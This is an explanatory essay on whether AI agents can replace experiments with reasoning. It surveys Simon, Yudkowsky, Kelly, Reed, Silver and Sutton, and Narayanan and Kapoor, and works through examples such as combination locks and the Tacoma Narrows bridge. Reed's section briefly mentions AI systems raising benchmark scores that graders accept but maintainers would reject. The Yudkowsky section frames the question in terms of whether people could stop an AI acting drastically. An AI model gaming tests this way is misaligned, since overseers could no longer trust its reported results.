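# Whether AI agents can achieve real-world results without trial and error

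## What an agent needs to turn a plan into a result

In economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a person, a firm, a warehouse robot or a program that books flights. To get a result in the world, an agent can think longer about what to do, or it can act and see what happens. Thinking takes time and computing power, but trying something requires materials, money and waiting, and some attempts can't be undone. The question is how much of the trying an agent can replace with thinking.

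Whether reasoning can replace experiment is an old question. In 1620, Francis Bacon called for experiments because he believed nature was far subtler than argument. AI has made the question practical because a laboratory or firm can now buy far more thinking than before, but the extra thinking doesn't make its cell cultures grow any faster.

### Three things a plan can lack

Arguments on the subject tend not to distinguish between working out what an agent's knowledge already implies, getting information the agent doesn't have, and having the means to act. Two small examples help show the differences.

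In chess, the board shows every piece and the rules fix what each piece may do, so the best move follows from what the player can see. A player who misses it needs only more or better thought to find it. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon imagined a being with unlimited powers of thought. It would know every consequence of a set of premises as soon as it had the premises. Simon describes computation as just "the spinning out of such consequences".

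Real players have to work out their moves. The Wikipedia article *Bounded rationality* compares chess with tic-tac-toe. To a game theorist, both are finite games in which both players see everything, and chess is harder only because minds are limited. Simon reports that strong players cope by recognising familiar patterns and searching very selectively, seldom looking at as many as 100 branches before they move. When he wrote, a good club player could still beat any program, but programs now beat everyone under the same rules.

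Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent knows everything its knowledge implies. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* describes one way to drop this assumption, which is to treat an agent as knowing only what its own algorithm can work out.

A lock with four wheels of ten digits each has 10,000 possible codes. Only one opens it, and nothing on the outside shows which. Simon's being with unlimited powers would do no better here than a child, because it lacks the information to work out the code. If it tries codes without repeating any, it will need about 5,000 tries on average and 10,000 at worst. If a neighbour then mentions that the code is a calendar date, day first, the being can narrow the list to 366 codes, and the average falls to about 184 tries. Guessing the owner's birthday might do better still. But as long as more than one code remains possible, the being can find the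 right one only by trying codes on the lock.

Simon had considered these two limits together in an earlier paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, where he called for a theory of choice that fits the information and computing capacity living creatures actually have.

Knowing the code is still not the same as opening the lock. An agent that knows it but sits in another building, or has no permission to touch the door, gets nowhere. Somebody with a bolt cutter, on the other hand, needs neither the code nor much thought. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, builds a small formula on this. I stands for intelligence, K for knowledge and C for control, meaning the set of actions an agent can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. Each gets a score between 0 and 1, and then

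competence = IKC + KC + C

The product IKC stands for discovery by reasoning, and it is zero if either knowledge or control is zero. KC stands for following a known recipe, which takes no great intelligence. C alone covers cases like the bolt cutter. Luuk calls the sum an accounting device and not a calibrated law, which seems right, since following a recipe takes at least a little intelligence. The sum does help catch a common mistake. People often argue that a very intelligent system would soon achieve something, without stating their assumption that it would also get the knowledge or access required.

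The line between lacking computation and lacking information is less sharp than the examples of chess and the lock suggest. Suppose the owner left a long letter in cipher that contains the code. A reader with unlimited computing power could work out the code from the letter, but to a real reader without the key, the letter is noise. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) surveys several attempts to build this difference into information theory. The classical measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power and memory. An observer with limits may not be able to extract everything the data contain, and processing the data can bring out structure that the observer could not use before. So a researcher who is stuck may not know whether they lack computation or information. I think much of the disagreement about AI and experiments is about whether the open problems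 of biology or engineering mainly lack computation, like the letter, or information, like the lock.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of extra thinking and extra action on web browsing. It tested a program built on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on 62 tasks from WebArena, a set of working practice websites that includes a shop, a forum and a map. At baseline, the program completed about 24% of the tasks. When it had to think again before each action, up to four times, success levelled off at around 26%, and it changed its chosen action only 15% of the time. Sampling several candidate actions and taking a majority vote helped even less. When the program was told to check again each time it declared a task finished, it often took further steps on the site, and success rose to at least 28%.

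The paper's explanation is that each further step brings in new information, whereas longer thinking reorganises what the agent already has. The results only weakly support this. The gain is about three tasks out of 62, the instruction to check again also prompts the agent to think, and a small model from 2025 reasons poorly by 2026 standards. But the explanation is hard to fault for any page the agent hasn't opened. For example, an agent can't find a cheaper hotel listed on the second page of search results by reasoning about the first page.

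### Trials, feedback and world models

A trial is an action in the world, or in the task itself, whose result the agent observes. An experiment is a trial that the agent chooses mainly for what it will learn from the result. Entering a likely code to open a bicycle lock is a trial, and turning a single wheel to hear whether the mechanism clicks is also an experiment. Feedback is information about the effect of an action that comes from outside the agent's own reasoning, so an agent that rereads its plan and finds it convincing has not received feedback.

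In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala uses research on human expertise to show how much skill depends on feedback. Practice alone does not build skill, since a person who never learns how an attempt went can repeat the same mistake for years. He cites the psychologist James Shanteau's comparison of professions, in which weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters perform well while stock brokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists perform badly. Forecasters face the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right.

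An agent follows an open-loop plan if it carries out every step without checking the results along the way, and a closed-loop plan if it revises the plan after observing each result. How much revising helps depends on the feedback. On an ordinary four-wheel combination lock, a wrong code rules out only itself, so revising is no better than trying the codes in a fixed order. If the lock is worn and clicks whenever a wheel reaches its correct digit, an agent that listens can set the wheels one at a time, trying at most 40 positions instead of up to 10,000 codes.

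A world model is what an agent uses internally to predict the results of an action. Sotala's example is a firefighter who imagines fastening a rescue harness at different points on a trapped person and rejects the points where it would exert dangerous force. Choosing actions by first trying them out in a model is called model-based planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses "world model" broadly, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or workings that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

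Zhu sorts decision problems by whether the agent knows how its actions change the world and whether it can see what state the world is in. In chess the agent has both kinds of knowledge, so it only needs to plan. With the lock, the agent understands the mechanism but cannot see its state. An agent that gives a patient a new compound may have no idea how the body will respond, and has to learn that from its own data or someone else's. When engineers have an imperfect model, they often use a closed-loop method called model predictive control. The controller uses the model to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again.

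Sample efficiency is how well an agent performs for a given number of trials or examples. Sotala describes intelligence in a similar way, as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, to predict which actions will bring the most reward. Prior knowledge, meaning whatever the agent knows before its first trial, can be mistaken for this ability. Someone who opens a combination lock on the third try may reason well, or may already know the owner's birthday. Luuk's definition of intelligence avoids this confusion by comparing how many of two systems' proposals pass the test when both can look up the same information and use the same amount of computing.

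### Two meanings of "without experiment"

An agent's prior knowledge can come from other people's trial and error. Simon remarks that Bobby Fischer in 1972 played chess differently from Paul Morphy in 1861, and that much of the difference came from what professional players had collectively learned in between. Fischer could avoid a bad opening by learning from other players' losses, without ever having lost with it himself.

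A large language model, a program that learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, is in Fischer's position to an extreme degree. Zhu points out that the text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences, and that a model that learns to predict it may learn a good deal about how the world responds. The text includes laboratory reports, repair manuals and complaints about recipes that went wrong, so the model's prior knowledge is in large part a record of other people's trials. Zhu also cautions that a model that predicts plausible text will not necessarily predict correctly what an unfamiliar intervention will do, or how a long chain of actions will end.

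"Without experiment" can mean without new experiments, so that the agent reasons from what it can read to a plan that works. Luuk's notion of accessible knowledge covers whatever a system can read with the access it starts with, and excludes anything it could learn only by measuring something or breaking into something. The phrase can also mean without any experiments ever, by anyone, in which case the agent would have to derive chemistry from logic and arithmetic. Hardly anybody claims that an agent could do that, and no language model could be used to test it.

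People nonetheless misunderstand each other on this point. In the long discussion of *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that argues for the power of reasoning, its author cited AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a case of getting more out of existing datasets than people had managed to. Those datasets did come from decades of laboratory work, but that doesn't refute the claim, which was about new experiments.

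The same author also uses "experience" in a narrower sense. He grants that engineers who wanted a rocket to fly on its first launch would need small-scale tests to learn the physics, but he still considers them to have no hands-on experience of rockets. By the definitions above, those tests are experiments, and the engineers skip a trial of the finished rocket.

### Where opinions divide

One view is that existing evidence constrains most answers so tightly that a good enough reasoner could do without most new experiments. Another is that an idea becomes dependable knowledge only when somebody has tested it against the world, and no amount of intelligence can avoid the time that testing takes. A third is that thinking and experiments are complements. Each makes the other more valuable, and the balance between them varies by field.

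People who hold these views agree on more than their slogans suggest. In the discussion under *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, a critic argues that even an unlimited intelligence could not play a pinball table expertly on the first try if it had seen only a photograph, because the photograph would not show the irregularities of the surface or the hidden flaws in the bumpers. The critic adds that an agent with a good camera would need only enough games to send the ball over the whole table, rather than the thousands a person plays. The essay's author does not dispute the example, but he denies that nature is much like the pinball table, because the laws of physics are simpler than the dents in one particular machine and everything anyone has measured contains some information about them.

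What remains in dispute is mostly a matter of questions like these:

- Do the data that people have already collected settle the matter, for someone who reasons about them well enough?
- If they do, can any real computer carry out the reasoning, or is it cheaper to build the thing and watch?
- How many trials remain once the agent has thought as well as it can, and can that number reach zero?
- How long does each experiment take from start to result (its latency), and how many must follow one another because each depends on the last (the serial depth)?
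- Where a failure would be final, can smaller or safer tests stand in for the real attempt?

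## The view that reasoning can replace most experiments

The best-known defender of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI. Whether he is right matters for safety as well as for the pace of research. People would have many chances to notice and stop an AI that had to experiment at length before it could do anything drastic, but few if it could work most things out in advance.

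### A message in the stars

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story that makes an argument. On its imaginary Earth, the average person has an IQ of 140 on today's scale, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, growing brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. People read the changes as ones and zeros and find that they form a grid of 512 by 256 cells, with 32 bits per cell. The changes stop after a month and a half, when the message totals about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte.

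After years of work, two theories remain: the grid is either a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by a fixed rule. To check that they aren't fooling themselves, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits cast doubt on the automaton theories. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and the scientists have to make major revisions to their physics. The fifth, sixth and seventh grids look much as everyone expected. The senders are slow, rather dim beings who are running humanity on a computer, and they suspect nothing when the humans escape.

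Yudkowsky's moral is that people waste nearly all the evidence their senses give them, and that Einstein, too, fell immensely far short of using it well. People sometimes object that a finite amount of data can teach only a finite amount. He agrees, but he thinks the limit lies far above anything people are used to. An observer can't expect one bit of data to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. If N theories are equally likely and a reasoner gets k bits of information on average from each observation, then

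observations needed ≈ log₂ N / k

An ideal reasoner needs about 30 yes-or-no observations to find the right theory among a billion. Someone who rules out a quarter of the remaining theories with each observation needs about 72, and someone who learns a hundredth of a bit from each needs about 3,000. Yudkowsky's standard for the ideal is Solomonoff induction, a formal method that would take infinite computing power. It considers every theory a computer could run, gives more weight to simpler ones and updates on the data.

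He then claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as the theory it thought most likely. This claim drew the most criticism.

The story itself supports a weaker claim, because its scientists still rely on a few observations and on other people's experiments. They need the second grid to drop a wrong theory and the third to repair a promising one, and they read the aliens' physics papers before building anything in the aliens' world. Yudkowsky also chose a universe whose physics his characters could guess.

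In 2022 a member of LessWrong tried something similar on real people. *contest an alien message* gave readers an unexplained binary file, supposedly from a friend at NASA. They had two weeks to work out what had produced it and did so in two days. As *alien message contest solution* explains, the file recorded the numbers passing through a queue. A rule took two numbers x and y from the front and put xy + 1, x − y and y − x at the back, except that it halved any number that had grown too large. The organiser took the result as evidence for the power of intelligence but thought the puzzle was too easy. The numbers were in a standard computer format, and the file held everything that had happened in the system, whereas a scientist usually has a few measurements of something much larger.

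### What practice adds

*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* (2023), by the LessWrong writer Ruthenis, disputes the common belief that some skills come only from practice. Ruthenis treats a skill as a set of rules of the form "in this environment, with this goal, that action tends to work". Which rules are correct depends only on the environment and the goal, so an agent that knew how the environment worked could calculate them and would learn nothing more from a record of past attempts.

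His example is a person who has forgotten tic-tac-toe and rereads the rules. That person sees at once that the centre square is a good place to start, without playing a game. Likewise, a mathematician who hears a new theorem doesn't learn to use it by writing down random strings of symbols.

Ruthenis gives two reasons why practice nevertheless seems indispensable. It is often the easiest way to find out how an environment works, and the human brain devotes more of its resources to quick intuition than to slow reasoning. People in a fight, for example, don't have time to work out where to put their fists. Ruthenis expects a superintelligence to have much more capacity for slow reasoning.

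The argument is sound, and close to true by definition, as long as the agent knows the structure. It holds for chess, where the player lacks only computation, and AI has become very good at problems like that. The Russian news report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) describes a test in which physicists gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems that called for known methods. A world-class expert would need almost a day for each. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved 49 at an average cost of under $3, and the physicists found that several answers they had marked wrong were right. The problem it missed required working backward from a curve to the equation behind it. The other models failed there too, but the wording was ambiguous, so this is only weak evidence that inferring a law is harder for them than applying one. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier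 Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, objects to scoring by right answers at all, since a model may be recalling familiar patterns, and proposes testing whether models can infer and use the rules of an unfamiliar physics.

### Ways to save an experiment

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They concede that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip on horseback, with two hours of riding and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. They argue that a clever enough shopper can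 also shorten the hour in the shop, and they list six ways to do it.

Proponents of this view say the most direct way to avoid a new experiment is to reread old data, because the answer may already be in them. If the old data fall short, a reasoner may think of a different test that is just as reliable and takes less time. Proponents also point to AIs that learn to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation.

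An AI agent can also run many rough tests side by side. If each test is right 70% of the time and the tests err independently, the majority of 25 tests will be right about 98% of the time. The gain disappears if the tests all err in the same way, for instance because they share a faulty reagent.

An experimenter can also combine many questions into one test and work out the separate answers afterwards. For example, if one of 1,000 bottles is contaminated and a paper strip can detect the contaminant, testing bottle by bottle could take 999 strips. The tester could instead number the bottles in binary and mix ten samples, one for each binary digit, each containing a drop from every bottle with a 1 in that place. The strips that detect the contaminant show which digits of the bad bottle's number are 1s, so ten strips identify the bottle in one round. This works only if exactly one bottle is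 bad and the strip can still detect a diluted drop, so the tester must already know a lot about the problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest building better apparatus, such as a single bacterium that makes every drug the AI wants to test, or one that takes instructions by radio. These ideas are speculative, and an AI would presumably need experiments to get either bacterium working.

Their last suggestion is to skip the test and build something that works whichever guess is true. By their account, the makers of the GPS satellites did this by providing for two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The method covers only possibilities that somebody has thought of, and it quickly gets expensive because the device has to handle every combination of guesses. Three independent unknowns with ten guesses each make 1,000 combinations. A satellite with both clocks also tests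 the theory, since its operators soon learn which clock keeps the right time.

Of the six, only rereading old data removes the need for a new trial. Building for every case moves the trial into normal use, and the other four are better ways of experimenting. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project because it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with researchers using improved methods to do most of the mapping in the last two years. That was also a better way of experimenting, since the researchers still had to measure the genome, although they became much faster at it.

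### Einstein and the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of the power of rereading is Einstein. General relativity predicts that starlight bends as it passes the Sun, twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives. Frank Dyson, Arthur Eddington and their colleagues checked this during the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919 and found that Einstein was right. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the test took eight years to arrive and that the wait held up no real progress, because careful thinkers already knew the theory was correct from its account of a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. Scientists gave Einstein little credit for explaining the drift because astronomers had measured it before he had the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call this rule of giving little credit for explaining known results a crutch for a civilisation whose scientists fool themselves or cheat.

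Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, so the wait for the 1919 eclipse test was really three and a half years. In 1911 he had published a figure for how much the sun bends starlight, but it was half the correct value. An accurate test would have contradicted that figure, which weakens the claim that he could have done without tests.

Proponents of this view have the stronger argument about Mercury's orbit. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), written by a theoretical physicist, defends the usual practice of giving a new prediction more weight than an explanation of something already known. The usual reason for this practice is that a theorist who knows the answer can adjust the theory to fit it. But the article grants that Einstein's theory produced the orbit's unexplained shift of 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree,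 without any such adjustment, so that reason doesn't apply here.

It is harder to argue that the data of 1915 pointed to general relativity before anyone had thought of it. Astronomers had attributed Mercury's drift to an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. That was a sensible guess, since they had found Neptune by similar reasoning. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks an AI built to reduce its prediction errors would have made the same guess, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. Einstein shows that a reasoner could do better with the same evidence, but he is a hand-picked example. The physicist at Science 2.0 recalls that many beautiful theories failed when tested, and the people who proposed them presumably found them convincing too.

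A few people have tried to repeat Einstein's feat with machines. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a language model that was trained on 22 billion tokens, or word fragments, of text written before 1900 and then practised reasoning about observations that the old physics couldn't explain. *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, a short Croatian news item by Berecki, reports that attempts such as Machina Mirabilis failed to rediscover relativity or quantum physics. These failures are weak evidence about stronger models, which learn from far more text. The leading models can't be tested this way because their training text already describes Einstein's work.

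### Three frames of a falling apple

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined Yudkowsky's claim about the apple. He accepts that a superintelligence could learn a lot from three frames, including the idea of solid objects that move in three dimensions and accelerate. But he argues that later frames mostly repeat earlier ones, and that more pixels don't help if they carry no relevant information, as when an excellent camera has its lens cap on.

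He starts with Newton's law, by which all masses attract each other. Suppose the webcam films two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. The force between them is

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

which would accelerate each apple by about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (His own figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small. Alone in empty space, the apples would meet after roughly a day, and not the five he gives.) Three frames of ordinary video span about a fifteenth of a second, and in that time the attraction would move an apple by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze pushes on it several billion times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction between two balls, he needed a 160 kg ball, a special balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

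The webcam shows two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory. To explain the fall by attraction, the viewer would have to assume an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. General relativity would be even harder to infer, because its predictions differ from Newton's only by tiny amounts, such as the drift in Mercury's orbit. In the formula above, k is practically zero for the choice between the two theories, and no amount of intelligence can raise it. The pictures of an apple and of grass in titotal's essay were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory.

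Some readers replied that general relativity might seem as simple as Newton's theory to a mind fluent in the mathematics of curved space, and that both theories fit everyday gravity. Titotal answered that this could be true for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but that three pictures don't contain that knowledge. Other readers suggested that the picture's colours and the way water drops bend light might supply it. Titotal replied that three colour channels of unknown frequency aren't a spectrum. Another reader pointed out that a full explanation of the video has to include the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the laws of physics. Those objects take much longer to describe than the laws, so a preference for the simplest overall explanation could favour the wrong laws.

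One of titotal's alternatives helps Yudkowsky, though. As The Decoder recounts, Einstein arrived at general relativity by imagining a physicist in an accelerating lift in space, who cannot tell acceleration from gravity. Two unequal apples falling at the same rate hint at the same idea. A superintelligence might well put general relativity on its list of candidates, and Yudkowsky's wording commits him to little more than that. Titotal took him to mean that the theory would be a likely candidate. Titotal's stronger reading is the relevant one for an agent that wants results, because the agent can't rely on a theory until it has some reason to prefer it to the others.

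### Finding out the structure

Commenters on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* similarly objected that Ruthenis assumes the agent knows the structure of its environment, which is what people say they need experience to learn. One commenter added that nobody can simulate a rocket engine or a stock market from the laws of physics. Engineers and economists use coarser models, and they need experiments to find out which ones work and under what conditions.

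Ruthenis admits that he should have dealt with hidden structure, but argues that designers can learn about it without trials of the thing itself. Besides the small-scale tests already mentioned, rocket designers could learn from experiments that have nothing to do with rockets. He grants that this would usually cost far more than building prototypes, but he sees it as an extension of what inventors already do, since they don't invent rockets by trying random arrangements of matter.

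This answer supports the claim that an agent can do without practice, but not the claim that it can do without experiments. It also depends on the designer being able to calculate how the separately learned laws act together, which the commenter on coarse models doubts. It can't supply facts about a particular object, such as the dents in the pinball table. Somebody has to examine the table to find those, though Ruthenis points out that sensors could do this without anyone playing a game.

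Ruthenis is less convincing on precision. A commenter argued that physical measurements are never exact, so plans based on them need correcting. Ruthenis replied that if a technology needs more precision than anyone can get, trial and error won't produce it either. But feedback can make up for knowledge that the designer never had. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees although nobody can predict every draught, because it measures the temperature and corrects the heating.

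### How much of the view survives

The claim about the apple fails if it means that an AI could know general relativity from three frames. The reader who argued hardest for the simplicity of general relativity said he wasn't defending the three-frame version. The broader claim that reasoning can replace most experiments is more plausible. An AI with access to the scientific record starts with far more than three frames, and if it learns more from each observation than people do, it will need fewer new ones. Even titotal thinks that an AI given the same experimental results could have found the laws of physics much faster than people did.

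An agent that can skip some experiments may not be able to skip *most* of them, and neither Ruthenis nor Yudkowsky and Soares estimate what share any field could do without. In their best examples, a short rule explains precise data. Yudkowsky says that the physics of our universe "is not that complicated in an absolute sense", and for the basic laws he may be right. Picking out a 1,000-byte law from all the others of that length takes as little as 8,000 bits of data. But a plan for a particular factory or patient may also depend on facts that don't follow from any short law. Learning a million independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, takes at least a million bits, and somebody has to measure whatever existing records don't contain. A good reasoner could avoid much of that work by realising that only a few hundred of those facts affect the plan.

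## The view that results come only through trial and error

The best-known statement of this view is "Thinkism," a 2008 post by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone is enough to solve a problem. He was arguing against the Singularity, the idea that an AI smarter than people would design even smarter ones and soon solve every technical problem.

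Kelly imagines such an AI appearing on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, one of the idea's main advocates. He predicts that "not much" would happen the next day. Believers expected the AI to take only hours to work out how proteins fold, then order proteins by email and have a working nanotechnology device a few days later.

### Missing data and calendar time

His main argument is that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. He says nobody could learn how cells age by reading all the scientific literature, because scientists haven't run enough of the experiments that would settle it. In his words, "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data." He also claims that without a particle collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new. That goes too far, since Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with measurements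 astronomers already had, but it is right about questions that existing measurements don't bear on.

Even an AI that knew exactly which experiments to run would have to wait for the results. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and faster thinking doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Kelly expects people to simulate cells eventually, but somebody will still have to check the simulations against real cells, and those checks can't go faster than the cells do.

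He still expects AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, and to ask questions no person would ask. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, an undated restatement published in The Technium, he writes that intelligence is "needed but is not sufficient" and must be combined with data, experience, imagination and perseverance. An AI might have imagination and perseverance without ever interacting with the world, so his argument depends on the need for data and experience.

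### A source of real problems

Kelly wrote before large language models existed. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that, for most kinds of work, even a model that has read most of what people have published still lacks the data Kelly said was missing. Reed disputes the prediction that AI companies will automate their own research and soon afterwards have a system that is superhuman at everything, without it ever leaving the data centre.

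Reed starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they have had the chance to practise. Practice requires real problems and some way of telling whether an attempt worked. Programmers have put both on the internet, because the code they share is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet holds only descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning no public archive records, step by step, how founders raise their second big round of investment. Even a model that learned a thousand times more from each example would gain nothing in work for which it has no examples.

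A company could write its own tests and let the AI practise on those, but a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. This is Goodhart's law, which Reed's title refers to. SWE-bench, for instance, tests whether AI systems can fix bugs in real software, and Reed reports that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that pass the automatic grading. An AI that improved itself against such tests could raise its scores for a long time without getting much better at the job.

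Reed's most interesting point, which he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some of the data can't exist in advance. A lock has its code before anyone tries to open it, but customers may have no settled opinion of a new product until they see it on sale next to its rivals, so a simulator would have nothing to copy. Firms regularly forecast demand, sometimes well, but the missing data limits how accurate their forecasts can be.

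One objection is that the AI could leave the data centre unpractised and learn very fast once outside. Reed answers that its designers couldn't tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on, and that evolution had such a set. But evolution also counts against his view, because it shaped human learning on problems such as finding food and getting on with neighbours, and people went on to learn chemistry. Reed warns of "bombastic claims" and describes his claim about the companies' data as partly a guess.

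Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, start from a similar premise but are much more hopeful about it. David Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They think AI has nearly used up the human data worth learning from, and that agents will now learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

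Silver and Sutton object in particular to training an AI on people's opinions of its answers. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is guessing that the cake will be good, whereas someone who eats the cake can report whether it was. An AI that learns only from the expert will never find a recipe that the expert undervalues. They also suggest that an AI trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing hypotheses against the world, and an agent that couldn't do so would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

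The best example given for this view, the mathematics program AlphaProof, supports only a weaker claim. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs and produced 100 million more through trial and error, working with software that checks each step. But whether a proof is valid follows from the axioms, so AlphaProof, like a chess player, needed more computation, not more information about the world.

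### Speed limits

Silver and Sutton mention near the end that new drugs need lengthy trials, and that such delays may act as a "natural brake" on AI's self-improvement. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make such delays their main subject in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes at length. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their account, researchers invent a method, firms build products on it, people start using the products, and organisations slowly change their habits and rules. Each stage depends on lessons from the later ones, so invention can't get far ahead of use.

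They compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero played chess against itself and surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars also improve by repeatedly driving and learning from the data they collect, but they do this on real roads, and the process took over two decades. Narayanan states the general lesson in a set of World Bank slides: "Learning from the internet is over." He thinks AI has to learn by doing from now on.

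Some of the limits are natural, such as the time a patient takes to recover, while others depend on what people will permit. Narayanan and Kapoor write that societies probably won't allow AI developers to scale up experiments on people and organisations quickly, and shouldn't. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* likewise places many of the limits on AI's power outside the AI systems, and adds that they should be there. But limits that depend on permission don't stop people who act without it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra points out that regulation and customers' preferences won't hold back harmful uses the way they hold back helpful ones.

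Narayanan also says there that the most convincing evidence against his view would be a real-world skill developed entirely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. Cotra thinks companies are hoping for something like this. After ten million rounds of practice on video games, an AI might need only 10,000 real examples to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million, though it could still make many mistakes on real legal work as it learned.

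### What failure teaches

A plan rests on a model of the situation, and the model leaves things out. As long as whatever it omits stays constant or does no harm, the plan succeeds and the planner learns nothing about the omission. A failure that the model ruled out shows that something is missing. (So does a success that it ruled out, but people investigate those less often.)

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Second Thoughts adds the example of Waymo, whose self-driving taxis crowded into a waiting area at night and honked at one another incessantly.

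The classic example from engineering is the Tacoma Narrows bridge in Washington State, which opened in July 1940 with the third-longest main span in the world, at 853 metres. The deck was only 12 metres wide, with solid steel girders along its sides. The engineers had calculated the steady sideways push of the wind and made the bridge strong enough for far worse storms than any that hit it. On 7 November, in a wind of about 68 km/h, the deck began to twist back and forth, and about an hour later it fell into the water.

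Their calculation had left out how the deck's own movement changes the force of the wind on it. Engineers call the result flutter. In simplified form, if θ is the angle of twist and U the wind speed, then

Iθ″ + (c − aU)θ′ + kθ = 0

I is the deck's resistance to being turned, k is its stiffness, c is the friction that slows the motion, and a is how strongly the moving air adds to it. The primes on θ denote its speed and acceleration. In a light wind, friction has the larger effect and each twist is smaller than the last. Once U exceeds c/a, the term in brackets becomes negative and each twist is larger than the last, until something breaks. An engineer who considers only a steady push on a motionless deck sets θ′ to zero, which removes the whole term, and more careful arithmetic on that model would never have restored it.

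The bridge collapse is weaker evidence for trial and error than it seems, because aircraft engineers already knew about flutter. British investigators had studied it in the tail of a bomber in 1916, and Theodore Theodorsen, at the US government's aeronautics laboratory, published a mathematical theory of it for wings in 1935. Wind had also wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. A designer who had read more widely might have seen the danger before the bridge was built.

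But reading alone probably wouldn't have given that designer a safe wind speed. Theodorsen's theory assumed a thin wing with air flowing smoothly past it, and the Tacoma deck had blunt sides that broke the air into eddies. For a shape like that, engineers had to test a model in a wind tunnel. F. B. Farquharson of the University of Washington was already testing models of the bridge, because it had rippled in the wind from the start. Days before the collapse, he suggested cutting holes in the girders or covering them with a streamlined shell. Better reading would have helped a great deal by replacing the disaster with a cheap experiment, but the designer would still have needed the experiment.

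A failure also may not reveal its cause. When the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, it was clear that the model lacked something, but investigators needed theory and further tests to work out what. Reed doubts that even a much better AI could design a superior military drone without advice from the front or seeing its first prototypes crash. He may be right, but the AI would then have to reason well about why they crashed.

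### Skill that nobody wrote down

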